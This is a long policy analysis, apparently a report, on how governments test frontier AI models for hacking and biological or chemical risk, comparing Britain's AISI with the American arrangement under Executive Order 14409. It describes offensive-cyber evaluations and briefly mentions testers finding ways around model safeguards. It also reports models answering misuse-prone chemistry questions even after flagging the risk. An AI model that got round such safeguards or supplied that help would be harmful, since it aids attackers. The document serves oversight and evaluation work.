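Suppose a model fails ten times in ten independent runs, and call its true success rate *p*. The chance of a single failure is 1 − *p*, so the chance of ten in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the highest success rate at which ten failures would still happen at least 5% of the time:

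(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

The ten failures are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds about 26% of the time. An attacker would be happy with much less. Someone whose attacks work 1% of the time, and who tries 100 times, has this chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%

More runs narrow the uncertainty slowly. Thirty failures in a row lower the upper limit on the success rate to just under 10%, and 100 lower it to about 3%. To rule out a success rate of 1%, testers would need 299 failures in a row. At $168 a run, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks, those runs would cost about $50,000. The actual cost could be higher because a failing model tends to use its whole budget. A government can afford that for one test of one model, but the total grows with each new version and network.

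The rule for judging test results also affects how often officials catch a dangerous model. If they treat a model as dangerous when it succeeds at least once in ten runs, they will catch a model with a true success rate of 26% about 95% of the time, one with a rate of 5% about 40% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% less than 10% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but they usually aren't fully so. All ten runs may use the same instructions and tools, so a badly chosen tool can make them all fail. Testers would then learn more by changing the set-up than by doing 100 more runs with the same tool, which would only make them more confident in a misleading answer. Real attacks are not independent either, because a company that notices the first failed break-in can block the next. An attacker who makes one attempt on each of 100 companies is less likely to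 be blocked this way, unless the victims warn one another.

Successes are more informative. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 out of 12 implies, at the same level of confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on that network. Mixed results are less precise. Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts on The Last Ones fit a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and the newer version's 6 in 10 fit a rate from about 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap so much that the apparent improvement could have been luck. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, though a few more attempts in April might have produced one too.

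### Trials with people: biology

Small samples cause the same difficulty in tests of biological risk, where each data point requires a person to spend weeks in a laboratory. Active Site, a private research group, ran the largest public trial of this kind. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone.

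The volunteers worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They used harmless materials to attempt tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to produce but not how, and let them try as often as they liked. The staff who marked the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant. A larger share of people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference just missed the usual standard for significance. People with AI also generally got further through the work, and led at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

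Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of roughly 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they combined all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That estimate is good evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025, but the true effect could still have been large enough to worry a biosecurity official.

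The trial also shows why written tests can mislead. In AISI's 2025 experiment, frontier models helped novices write feasible laboratory instructions, but the volunteers in Hong and colleagues' trial had to carry theirs out. Models often gave them wrong genetic sequences or materials, which a novice is unlikely to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

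The models in the trial were old by the end of 2026, since none had been released that year. Volunteers could use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, older GPT-4 family, o3 and o4-mini. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added only when they were released in August 2025. The filters meant to block dangerous biological answers were off, so the trial measured ability rather than safeguards. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer tools and more skilful users could change them.

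Cyber research shows how quickly such a result can go out of date. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a study in which novices, and even people with some technical background, found the harder capture-the-flag challenges very difficult when given eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. RAND later found that people without cyber expertise could solve all of those challenges with newer AI agents, which do the work themselves instead of giving users advice to follow. Biology still requires physical laboratory work, so the same jump may not happen there, but there is little reason to assume that the mid-2025 result still holds.

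A government can't run a trial like this before each release. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, nearly twice the 30 days of access in Executive Order 14409, and the results came out six months after that work ended. Trials can still help officials decide how far to trust quicker tests. If novices fail in the laboratory with a model that scores well on written tests, officials should give those scores less weight, at least until someone repeats the trial with newer models.

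### Written questions: chemistry

DualChem, a test of chemical knowledge, is an example of the quicker kind. Scale AI developed it with the US testing centre, CAISSI, which chose the subject. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it contains 600 questions on topics such as designing and making molecules. It asks realistic questions whose answers could help someone make either a useful substance or a dangerous one, whereas earlier tests concentrated on openly harmful requests.

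Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. To judge how dangerous a score of 67% is, an official would need to know how trained chemists would score, and how novices would score using a search engine. Even then, the biology trial suggests that a person who has a correct answer may not be able to use it to make a substance.

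The results on safeguards are more directly useful, because a developer can act on them before release even if no one has settled how much chemistry capability is too much. Models often rated the seriousness of a question differently from experts, and mostly answered even when they had identified that the information could be misused. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

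### From a score to a decision

OpenAI has published its highest threshold for hacking, which it calls "Critical". A model reaches it if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

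"Cannot rule out" is a demanding standard for a developer because it puts the burden of proof on those who think a model is safe. If a success rate of 26% counted as dangerous, ten failed runs would not be enough to meet the standard. Under the opposite rule, officials would act only once testers had demonstrated the ability, so the model would pass after the same ten failures.

The public wording of a threshold doesn't settle every case, but it can show readers what is in dispute. AISI thought its Zero Energy results supported the Critical rating because the models, given a general goal, had carried out a new attack on a hardened network. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not see it succeed against "fully hardened targets". The two used different targets, so both may be right. The rating then depends on how well protected a network must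 be to count as hardened.

Some people doubt that high scores mean much. GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, but sceptics quoted by the research group Epoch AI have pointed out that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to treating a score as a forecast of harm, but a weaker reason to ignore scores, because safeguards may have stopped some misuse and victims can take months to discover a break-in.

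The American threshold works differently from OpenAI's. Section 3(a) of Executive Order 14409, which requires the classified test of hacking ability, also requires agencies to determine the threshold for a covered frontier model. Under the Federal Register text, the NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Read strictly, that phrase refers to setting the threshold. But after that, the order provides only a way for developers to ask the government whether a model qualifies, and it names nobody else to answer them, so the director may also decide on individual models.

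The order contains no score, task or success rate, and the framework that agencies wrote for developers apparently doesn't either. Axios found that the framework relies on the terms "state-of-the-art" abilities and "national security risks", which have no clear definition. The second term could include biological weapons, which would make the framework broader than the order's test of hacking ability, or it could mean only hacking. The public doesn't know which meaning applies, though developers who have seen the full text may.

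"State-of-the-art" is also a problematic criterion because it compares a model with its rivals. Mythos Preview was state-of-the-art in April 2026 but not by December, even though it had lost none of its abilities. If another company had built an equally capable model in December, a strict reading would have let that model through without review. One argument for allowing this is that defenders would have had months to prepare for those abilities, but that holds only if they did prepare.

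A threshold fixed at one level of ability has the opposite problem, because more and more models pass it. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, rather than every eight months as it had estimated earlier. At that pace, length grows by about 80% in four months, so if only the best model could pass a threshold on 1 August, several ordinary ones might pass it by 1 December. The order tells agencies to "maintain" their classified process as well as develop it. They may have to revise both the test and the threshold several times a year. AISI found that a cyber range that had taken five months to build was beaten the first time it was used.

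### The dispute over a secret threshold

In early August, the White House would not disclose who had seen its framework for testing AI models, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported the same on 13 October.

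The Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy organisation, objects less to the secrecy than to the NSA director's power. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as letting the director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the process with the right technical knowledge could then catch an error. This is a concern even if everyone acts in good faith, because an official who has chosen a test is likely to trust it, and a developer who disagrees with the result has no published standard to argue from.

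AISI's mistake with Zero Energy gave the models more access at the start than the testers had intended, which could have turned a failure into a success. AISI disclosed this, so readers could adjust their conclusions. The same mistake in a classified test might push a model over the threshold, and neither the developer nor Congress would necessarily learn why. An error in the other direction would be worse, because a dangerous model would be released to the public without review.

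To address this, the Federation proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centres, which are organisations outside the government that work mainly for it under long-term contracts. It names four: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The defence department would designate qualified centres as assessors, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud computing services in a similar way, through a programme called FedRAMP.

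These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and several have already worked on AI and cybersecurity for the same agencies. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. A company such as Scale is less clearly independent of that money, because it builds tests for both public and private customers.

They would be less independent of the government. The defence department sponsors some of the centres and would choose the assessors, and the NSA is part of that department. A centre that relies on defence contracts might hesitate to tell the NSA director that the agency's test is flawed. It could still find technical mistakes, which often don't embarrass senior officials. An assessor checking whether the threshold itself is reasonable would need more independence, which it might get by reporting to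 Congress as well as to the agencies.

The Federation accepts that another layer of review would take time and money. AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took four days, from 10 to 13 November, so a second team could probably repeat a few runs within a 30-day review, but it could not design a new test in that time. The assessors would be most useful before a model arrives, testing the benchmark on older models and looking for faults in it.

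The order doesn't say why the benchmark is classified, but there are good reasons to classify it. Once test questions are published, they end up in models' training data and soon measure memory instead of skill. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, gave FedScoop this reason for keeping DualChem's questions from developers. A detailed hacking test could also give attackers ideas, or show them which weaknesses in American networks worry the NSA most. A developer that knew the exact pass mark could adjust its model to score just below it.

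Those reasons are strongest for hiding the test tasks. They give some support for hiding the exact score that triggers a review, but very little for hiding the rules about who takes part, what happens during the 30 days or how a company can dispute a result. OpenAI's public definition of "Critical" reveals no test questions. AISI publishes how many times each model ran, how much the runs cost and what went wrong, which is enough for outsiders to judge how far to trust a result.

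Secrecy is also a problem for a voluntary scheme, because companies that have not seen the framework cannot tell when to come forward. The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials could tell companies more without publishing anything. According to Axios, officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. This makes one person's mistake less likely to decide the outcome, though the officials may all be relying on the same classified test.

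## How testing bodies work with security and defence departments

When a model does alarmingly well in a test, judging how dangerous it would be in the real world requires knowing which attackers are active and what is holding them back. Testers know what the model did, but much of this other information is kept secret by intelligence officers, police and weapons scientists. Britain brings testers and these experts together around a civilian institute. The United States has put an intelligence agency in charge of judging models' hacking ability, while a civilian centre still tests models but has much less authority.

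### Britain's civilian institute

AISI, part of the science department, gets test results first, and other bodies join in depending on the danger. Kyle (2025) described the arrangement in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. AISI works with Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, to assess scientific abilities that have both peaceful and harmful uses, and draws on the NCSC for cyberattacks. Kyle also set up a team on criminal misuse, which does research with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Another partner, the Laboratory for AI Security Research, brings government, universities and companies together to study threats to and from AI systems.

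The NCSC belongs to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so its experts can compare a model's methods with those of foreign hackers. Dstl's scientists can judge whether instructions that look dangerous would work in a laboratory. AISI needs this help because a civilian tester may not recognise when a model uses a technique that a hostile state has been trying to perfect.

The partners are publicly listed, but there is no public account of who makes the final judgement about the threat if they disagree. The science department's Central AI Risk Function, which monitors AI risks across government, would be a natural place to combine AISI's findings with those of other departments, but Kyle's letter does not mention it. Asked by an MP whether the government would publish an AI security strategy, Narayan, the AI minister, pointed in March 2026 to the broader National Security Strategy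 and AISI's work but did not promise one, according to Parallel Parliament.

AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release. In the House of Lords on 16 June 2026, one peer said that AISI had found ways around both models' safeguards, including weaknesses that could let users extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released them anyway. In the Hansard record that Westminster Brief republished, the minister did not dispute this. She replied that the government had worked with the NCSC to advise companies and regulators, and that many basic precautions would make the new models less effective as weapons.

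This exchange shows most of how Britain handles test findings. AISI gives its findings to the developer, the NCSC helps turn them into advice for possible victims, and the developer decides whether to release the model. The peer wanted AISI to have the legal power to delay a launch, and in reply the minister defended regulation by each industry's existing authorities. Nobody in the debate said how many of the weaknesses Anthropic had fixed before the launch, so it is hard to tell whether the company ignored the warning or acted on part of it.

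Defence ministers have talked more about dependence on foreign AI than about test results. In a written answer reported by Allison, the editor of the UK Defence Journal, the defence minister Luke Pollard told an MP that a few overseas countries now develop most advanced AI. He said this makes it harder to balance the capabilities Britain wants against "the assurance and freedom of action we need", and proposed cooperation with allies, talks with industry and investment at home in response. The British system has a conflict of interest, because the ministry wants to use these models and its laboratory helps assess them. However, the ministry does not run the tests or control what AISI publishes.

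### America's intelligence agency

The American route for a worrying hacking result starts with Executive Order 14409. Even before Trump signed the order, White House officials were planning a large role for the NSA, and Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported that the agency might handle classified tests. The final text, as the Federal Register printed it, divides the work like this:

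| Body | Designing the test and the framework | Setting the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, for the defence secretary | joint lead | its director decides |
| Treasury | joint lead | no stated role |
| CISA, for the homeland security secretary | joint lead | the NSA director consults its head |
| National cyber director, for the White House chief of staff | consulted | consulted |
| President's science adviser | consulted | consulted |
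| NIST, for the commerce secretary | consulted | no stated role |
| Other defence department officials | no stated role | consulted "as appropriate" |

The NSA director sets the threshold and may consult other defence department officials, but does not have to consult CAISI, as NIST's civilian testing centre was then called. CAISI's staff had tested frontier models for two years. NIST can still influence the result earlier, while the agencies design the test, and the order lets them coordinate with other bodies. But if CAISI's experts think the threshold is too high, they have no guaranteed way to raise this with the director.

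When a developer submits a worrying model, the NSA can add to the review what it knows about foreign hackers and the networks they attack. Officials then decide how much to tell the company, from only the verdict to a full account of the test. The order sets out no next step after the review and assigns nobody to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

A worrying result in biology or chemistry goes to the civilian centre instead, because the order's threshold concerns only hacking. The centre's remit from NIST includes coordinating with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the president's science office and the intelligence agencies. One model could therefore go through two reviews, and the order does not require anyone to combine the results.

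Politicians made the first big decisions in June 2026, before the framework was ready. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed and then approved the broad release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision on Anthropic's models to a contest among people close to the president, including Sacks, Bessent, the chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical abilities. His staff seem to have tested the model only days before the government took it offline, and their findings seem to have had little influence.

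In a later case, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and the testing centre about their unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The administration asked them to pause this research. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. The NSA then warned the public in early December, sooner than the companies had expected.

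The NSA has disputed part of this account, saying that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research on cryptography, as DiMolfetta (2026) noted the same day in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*. The account and the denial could both be accurate, since a request to stop one line of research need not slow AI in general.

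If VandeHei is right, the case illustrates what an intelligence agency can add. The companies knew how far their mathematics had advanced, but the NSA knew which government systems relied on the encryption and probably had a better idea of how a foreign agency would exploit a weakness. VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and that the NSA examined such models more thoroughly than the public knew. He thought that Trump had probably chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the White House task force on AI partly because Clayton oversees the NSA. Under that arrangement, intelligence officials would both assess a model and strongly influence what happens to it.

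### Whether the White House silenced CAISI

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. The story, recounted in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relied on unnamed sources and identified the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those who gave the instruction. CAISI could still test models and share results inside government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

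Ted Budd, a Republican senator, responded to the report by writing to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June. He supported the NSA's involvement. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), he argued that public findings help outside researchers and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. He asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing "to the extent possible".

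CAISI soon published again. NIST's list of its reports includes assessments of three Chinese models released between June and August: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. In the first, a 21-page report, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release but had only caught up with an American model from the previous December. UK AISI and CAISI jointly studied the second model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI also issued guidance on testing and on handling incidents.

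So the pause either ended quickly or never applied to Chinese models. The last such report on an American frontier model in the list is the joint test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, a year and a half before the June instruction. The instruction may have stopped reports that CAISI was about to publish, but there was no regular series of public reports on American models for it to end. Even before June, American readers were learning more from their government about Chinese models than about the American models they were more likely to use.

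Other events suggest that CAISI has lost standing. The administration reportedly forced out its director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Transformer attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. It also reported that in May the Commerce Department removed the details of CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation.

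The centre's duties changed little when it was renamed CAISSI in the autumn. NIST's current description of the centre opens the same way as the Commerce Department's June 2025 announcement of CAISI, except that it says "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI". In that announcement the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". A year later the administration itself cited national security as its reason for reviewing models, and it gave the leading role to a different agency.

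The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in late June 2026, would write the centre's duties into law and let it receive $20 million a year. The bill also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST. According to Transformer, some legislators have discussed moving it to the energy, defence or state department, because the Commerce Department's task of promoting economic growth can conflict with a tester's concern for safety. A move to the defence department would give the testers easier access to secret intelligence, but it would also place them under a department that buys the models.

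### Strengths and weaknesses of the two designs

VandeHei seems to overstate the case in calling the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test leading models properly. AISI, a civilian body, built the Zero Energy range, though with outside help. Transformer reports that many people credit CAISI with some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI. The NSA's clearest advantage is in code-breaking, where no civilian tester has comparable staff or tools.

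CAISI has lacked money more than skill. For 2026 it had about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million government loan. AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. According to Transformer, the safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have told the companies about others privately, but a difference like this is to be expected given the budgets.

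The NSA's work also has no clear budget. In its review of the order, the Congressional Research Service noted that agencies must rely on existing funds, and that the order does not specify what resources they will have for technical work such as designing the test. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute critical of the administration, argued in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that earlier cuts at federal agencies had undermined trust in their capacity to oversee AI. This matters most for CISA, which has to turn a secret finding into practical help for hospitals and water companies.

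The American design gives testers better access to secrets. NSA testers can build a test around methods they have watched foreign hackers use, without having to persuade another agency to share them. AISI depends on the NCSC for such information, though personal connections help. Transformer reported that AISI's interim director had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, and that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. A warning from AISI can therefore reach the top of government without a formal procedure, at least while those people hold those jobs.

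Neither design makes the testers fully independent. AISI needs developers to keep giving it access to their models. The minister told the Lords that AISI had early access because developers respected it, which implies that it might lose that access if it annoyed them. AISI's parent department also tries to attract investment in AI. Kyle's statement renaming the institute began with a plan to build one of the world's biggest clusters of AI companies. CAISI had the same problem at the Commerce Department, and the removal of Burns showed that the White House could replace its head at will.

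The American arrangement can produce a binding decision faster, as the export controls showed, but that speed depended on a few people in the White House acting outside any published procedure. AISI can also test quickly, and Britain can issue defensive advice without anyone's permission. But Britain cannot make a company wait, so the usefulness of a quick test result depends on how the developer responds.

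Britain does better than the United States on public accountability. AISI publishes many of its results and has disclosed its own testing accident. Ministers answer questions in Parliament, though sometimes evasively. The NSA answers mainly to the president and to congressional committees that hear secret evidence in private. These committees can catch abuses but are less likely to spot a badly designed test.

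### When the assessor also wants the model

Three days after the executive order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which covers the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes its purpose as getting the best AI to soldiers and intelligence staff and ensuring they use it responsibly. The full text, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), directs agencies to make the most advanced frontier models available to both groups "without delay". Agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to change their buying procedures so that they could quickly adopt new models from several companies.

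Within the same 120 days, the NSA director and other officials had to submit standard methods for testing the AI systems that these agencies use. The director was therefore helping to write safety tests for models while under orders to get them into use quickly. The memorandum requires reliable and controllable systems, and a commander has good reason to want a proper test of a tool that soldiers will depend on. But that test measures whether the model works well for its owner, while the test under Executive Order 14409 measures how much damage it could do in someone else's hands. A model that is very good at hacking might do well on the agencies' test because of the same ability that would cause alarm under the order.

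The NSA's own AI centre, called the AI Security Center in NSPM-11 and since renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center, has a similar mixture of tasks. According to the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, it promotes the secure development and adoption of AI in sensitive government systems and in the companies that supply the military. Its partners include industry, universities and other intelligence agencies. Much of its work is protecting AI from theft and tampering. Under NSPM-11, it is meant to help companies do this through joint attack exercises, shared intelligence and staff vetting. A company that gets this help has a reason to cooperate with the NSA's tests and to avoid disputes over the results.

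The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August 2026 that "we want access to all the models" and added that the agency would use that access. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* points out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or testing it for security. Kosiba did not say which companies were involved or whether any of them had provided an unreleased model.

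After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", the Pentagon listed the company as a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems. Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. Although the NSA is part of the defence department, it obtained exceptions and used versions of Anthropic's Mythos model experimentally. Officials told the New York Times, as Defense One recounts, that the agency was using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and measuring how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

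The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's restrictions rather than the quality of its product. NSPM-11 turned that objection into policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, switch off or substantially change an AI system that the military depends on. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, but can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for testing and for sharing intelligence on threats. These exceptions allow work such as the NSA's experiments with Mythos.

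The arrangement still gives the NSA several reasons to judge a model on grounds other than its danger to the public. The agency's director sets the threshold for covered frontier models, and once a model qualifies, the government can get it up to 30 days before anyone except the developer. A low threshold would give the agency early access to more models it could use for hacking. A long delay before general release would also help its spies, because foreign defenders could not yet use the model to find their own weak points. But an agency that relies on a supplier may hesitate to call that supplier's next model dangerous. The NSA's decisions about Anthropic also affect a company that the agency's own department has been fighting in court.

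Software flaws are one example of this conflict. Suppose the NSA uses a new model to examine a foreign network and finds an unknown flaw in a common program. It can keep the flaw secret and go on spying, but that leaves any American hospitals and banks running the same program exposed. If it reports the flaw, the developer can repair it, but the foreign target will probably install the repair too. This dilemma is much older than AI, but the agency could face it far more often if a model finds flaws by the thousand.

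Even so, excluding the NSA from testing would make the tests worse, because people who break into networks for a living are good judges of tools for that work. It would be safer to separate the staff who assess a model from those who want to use it in operations. The civilian centre could also see the assessment and have the right to record its disagreement. The order makes the government's early access subject to "appropriate" requirements on use, and a strict rule could let the NSA test an unreleased model but not use it for spying. The public cannot tell whether the agencies wrote such a rule, because the White House has not released the text of the voluntary framework.

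Kosiba said that people would "double-, triple-check" the models' output to make sure that the agency complied with the law. NSPM-11 likewise makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, dismissed the memorandum's references to constitutional rights as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Its criticism concerns surveillance more than weapons, but is also relevant to testing, because in both cases the agency mostly checks its own work.

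### The unpublished framework

The White House announced in early August 2026 that the framework was complete but did not publish the text. The order had classified the test of hacking ability but not the rules for companies, so many observers expected the rules to be public. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, an official said that the White House would not necessarily share something with everyone merely because it was unclassified, which does little to explain why it withheld the text. The official added that talks with industry were still under way. That could justify a delay of a few weeks, but the text was still unpublished in October.

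Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline. An official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies, and the White House called a meeting with some of them for 4 August. Getting early comments from the three leading developers made sense because they were the most likely to have a model that qualified, but it also gave them a chance to shape rules that their rivals could not read.

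Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, made this complaint on behalf of smaller developers and noted that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework does not apply to open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026), so open-source developers have no review to prepare for, and the harm to them is easy to overstate. The exemption also fits a wider policy, since Cairncross wants other countries to adopt American open-source AI, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), and a review might slow its spread.

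A small company that wants to sell a closed model next year would need to know how to protect the model during a review, what the NSA could do with it and how long customers might have to wait. OpenAI can ask officials it already meets, but a start-up may have to guess, and investors may prefer a company that can get answers. Open-source developers also cannot check how firm their exemption is, or whether a sufficiently dangerous open model would lose it.

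*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that more than two dozen organisations of the left and right had signed a letter asking for the framework's text. Lawmakers had already criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" approach in August, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). Several senators wrote to ask for details. Democrats were still pressing for answers two months later, and *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) described their efforts as a sustained campaign.

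They worry partly about favouritism. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, describes a scenario in which the administration chooses the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that officials have considered this. The example is still useful because, under unpublished rules, nobody outside the process could show that it had not happened. An administration that chose partners fairly would benefit from being able to prove it.

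VandeHei calls the same cooperation between officials and companies "smart, proactive thinking". That view is reasonable in the encryption case, because early publicity could have shown hostile governments where to look. But the White House could, without helping attackers, publish a rule on whether the NSA may use a model it is supposed to be assessing.

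## Who gets access before the public: agencies, companies and allies

The White House's unpublished framework also covers the choice of trusted partners, whose early access is meant to give defenders a head start. A browser maker that uses this access to repair its code protects everyone who installs the update, so a few hundred partners could make hundreds of millions of computers safer.

Early access works only if the partners repair flaws nearly as fast as they find them, and if general release is delayed long enough for them to do so. Defenders without early access have to wait until then, and will face the same attackers afterwards.

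### What the order allows

Under section 3(b) of Executive Order 14409, a developer can approach officials about a model it is still building. If the model qualifies for review, the government can have access to it for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The partners that officials help choose get early access in order to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

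If a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. If the public then gets it two months after the partners, on 1 December, that is 91 days after the government could first have it. The order doesn't set the length of the partners' period, so it could last a week or a year.

News reports often left out the period when partners get access before the public. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* didn't mention it in July, and Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, mentioned only a period of up to 30 days to assess models before their release.

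The order calls for protection against leaks and disloyal insiders during the government's 30 days but leaves the details to the framework. People at the August briefings told Axios that the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them and limits on employees' access. The logs would help investigators trace leaks and would probably deter some. They would be less effective against an official who is allowed to use the model and remembers the previously unknown software flaws it found, which would be valuable to a thief even without the model.

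### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried a staged release before any of these rules existed. When it launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, its partners were the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Nvidia, Apple and Broadcom, the networking and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and volunteers often maintain.

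On 2 June, the day Trump signed the executive order, Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new group included more organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications, and each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

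Anthropic reported in May that after a month the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla, which also tested the model, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

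By October, Anthropic put the partners' total for April to July at 129,000 or more verified vulnerabilities, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic had verified another 5,500 in open-source software. Developers or reviewers had rated more than 33,000 of the combined total as serious. Anthropic thought the true impact was at least five times higher, because only some partners had answered its survey. Outsiders cannot check the partners' figures, and both the partners and Anthropic benefit from reporting a large number.

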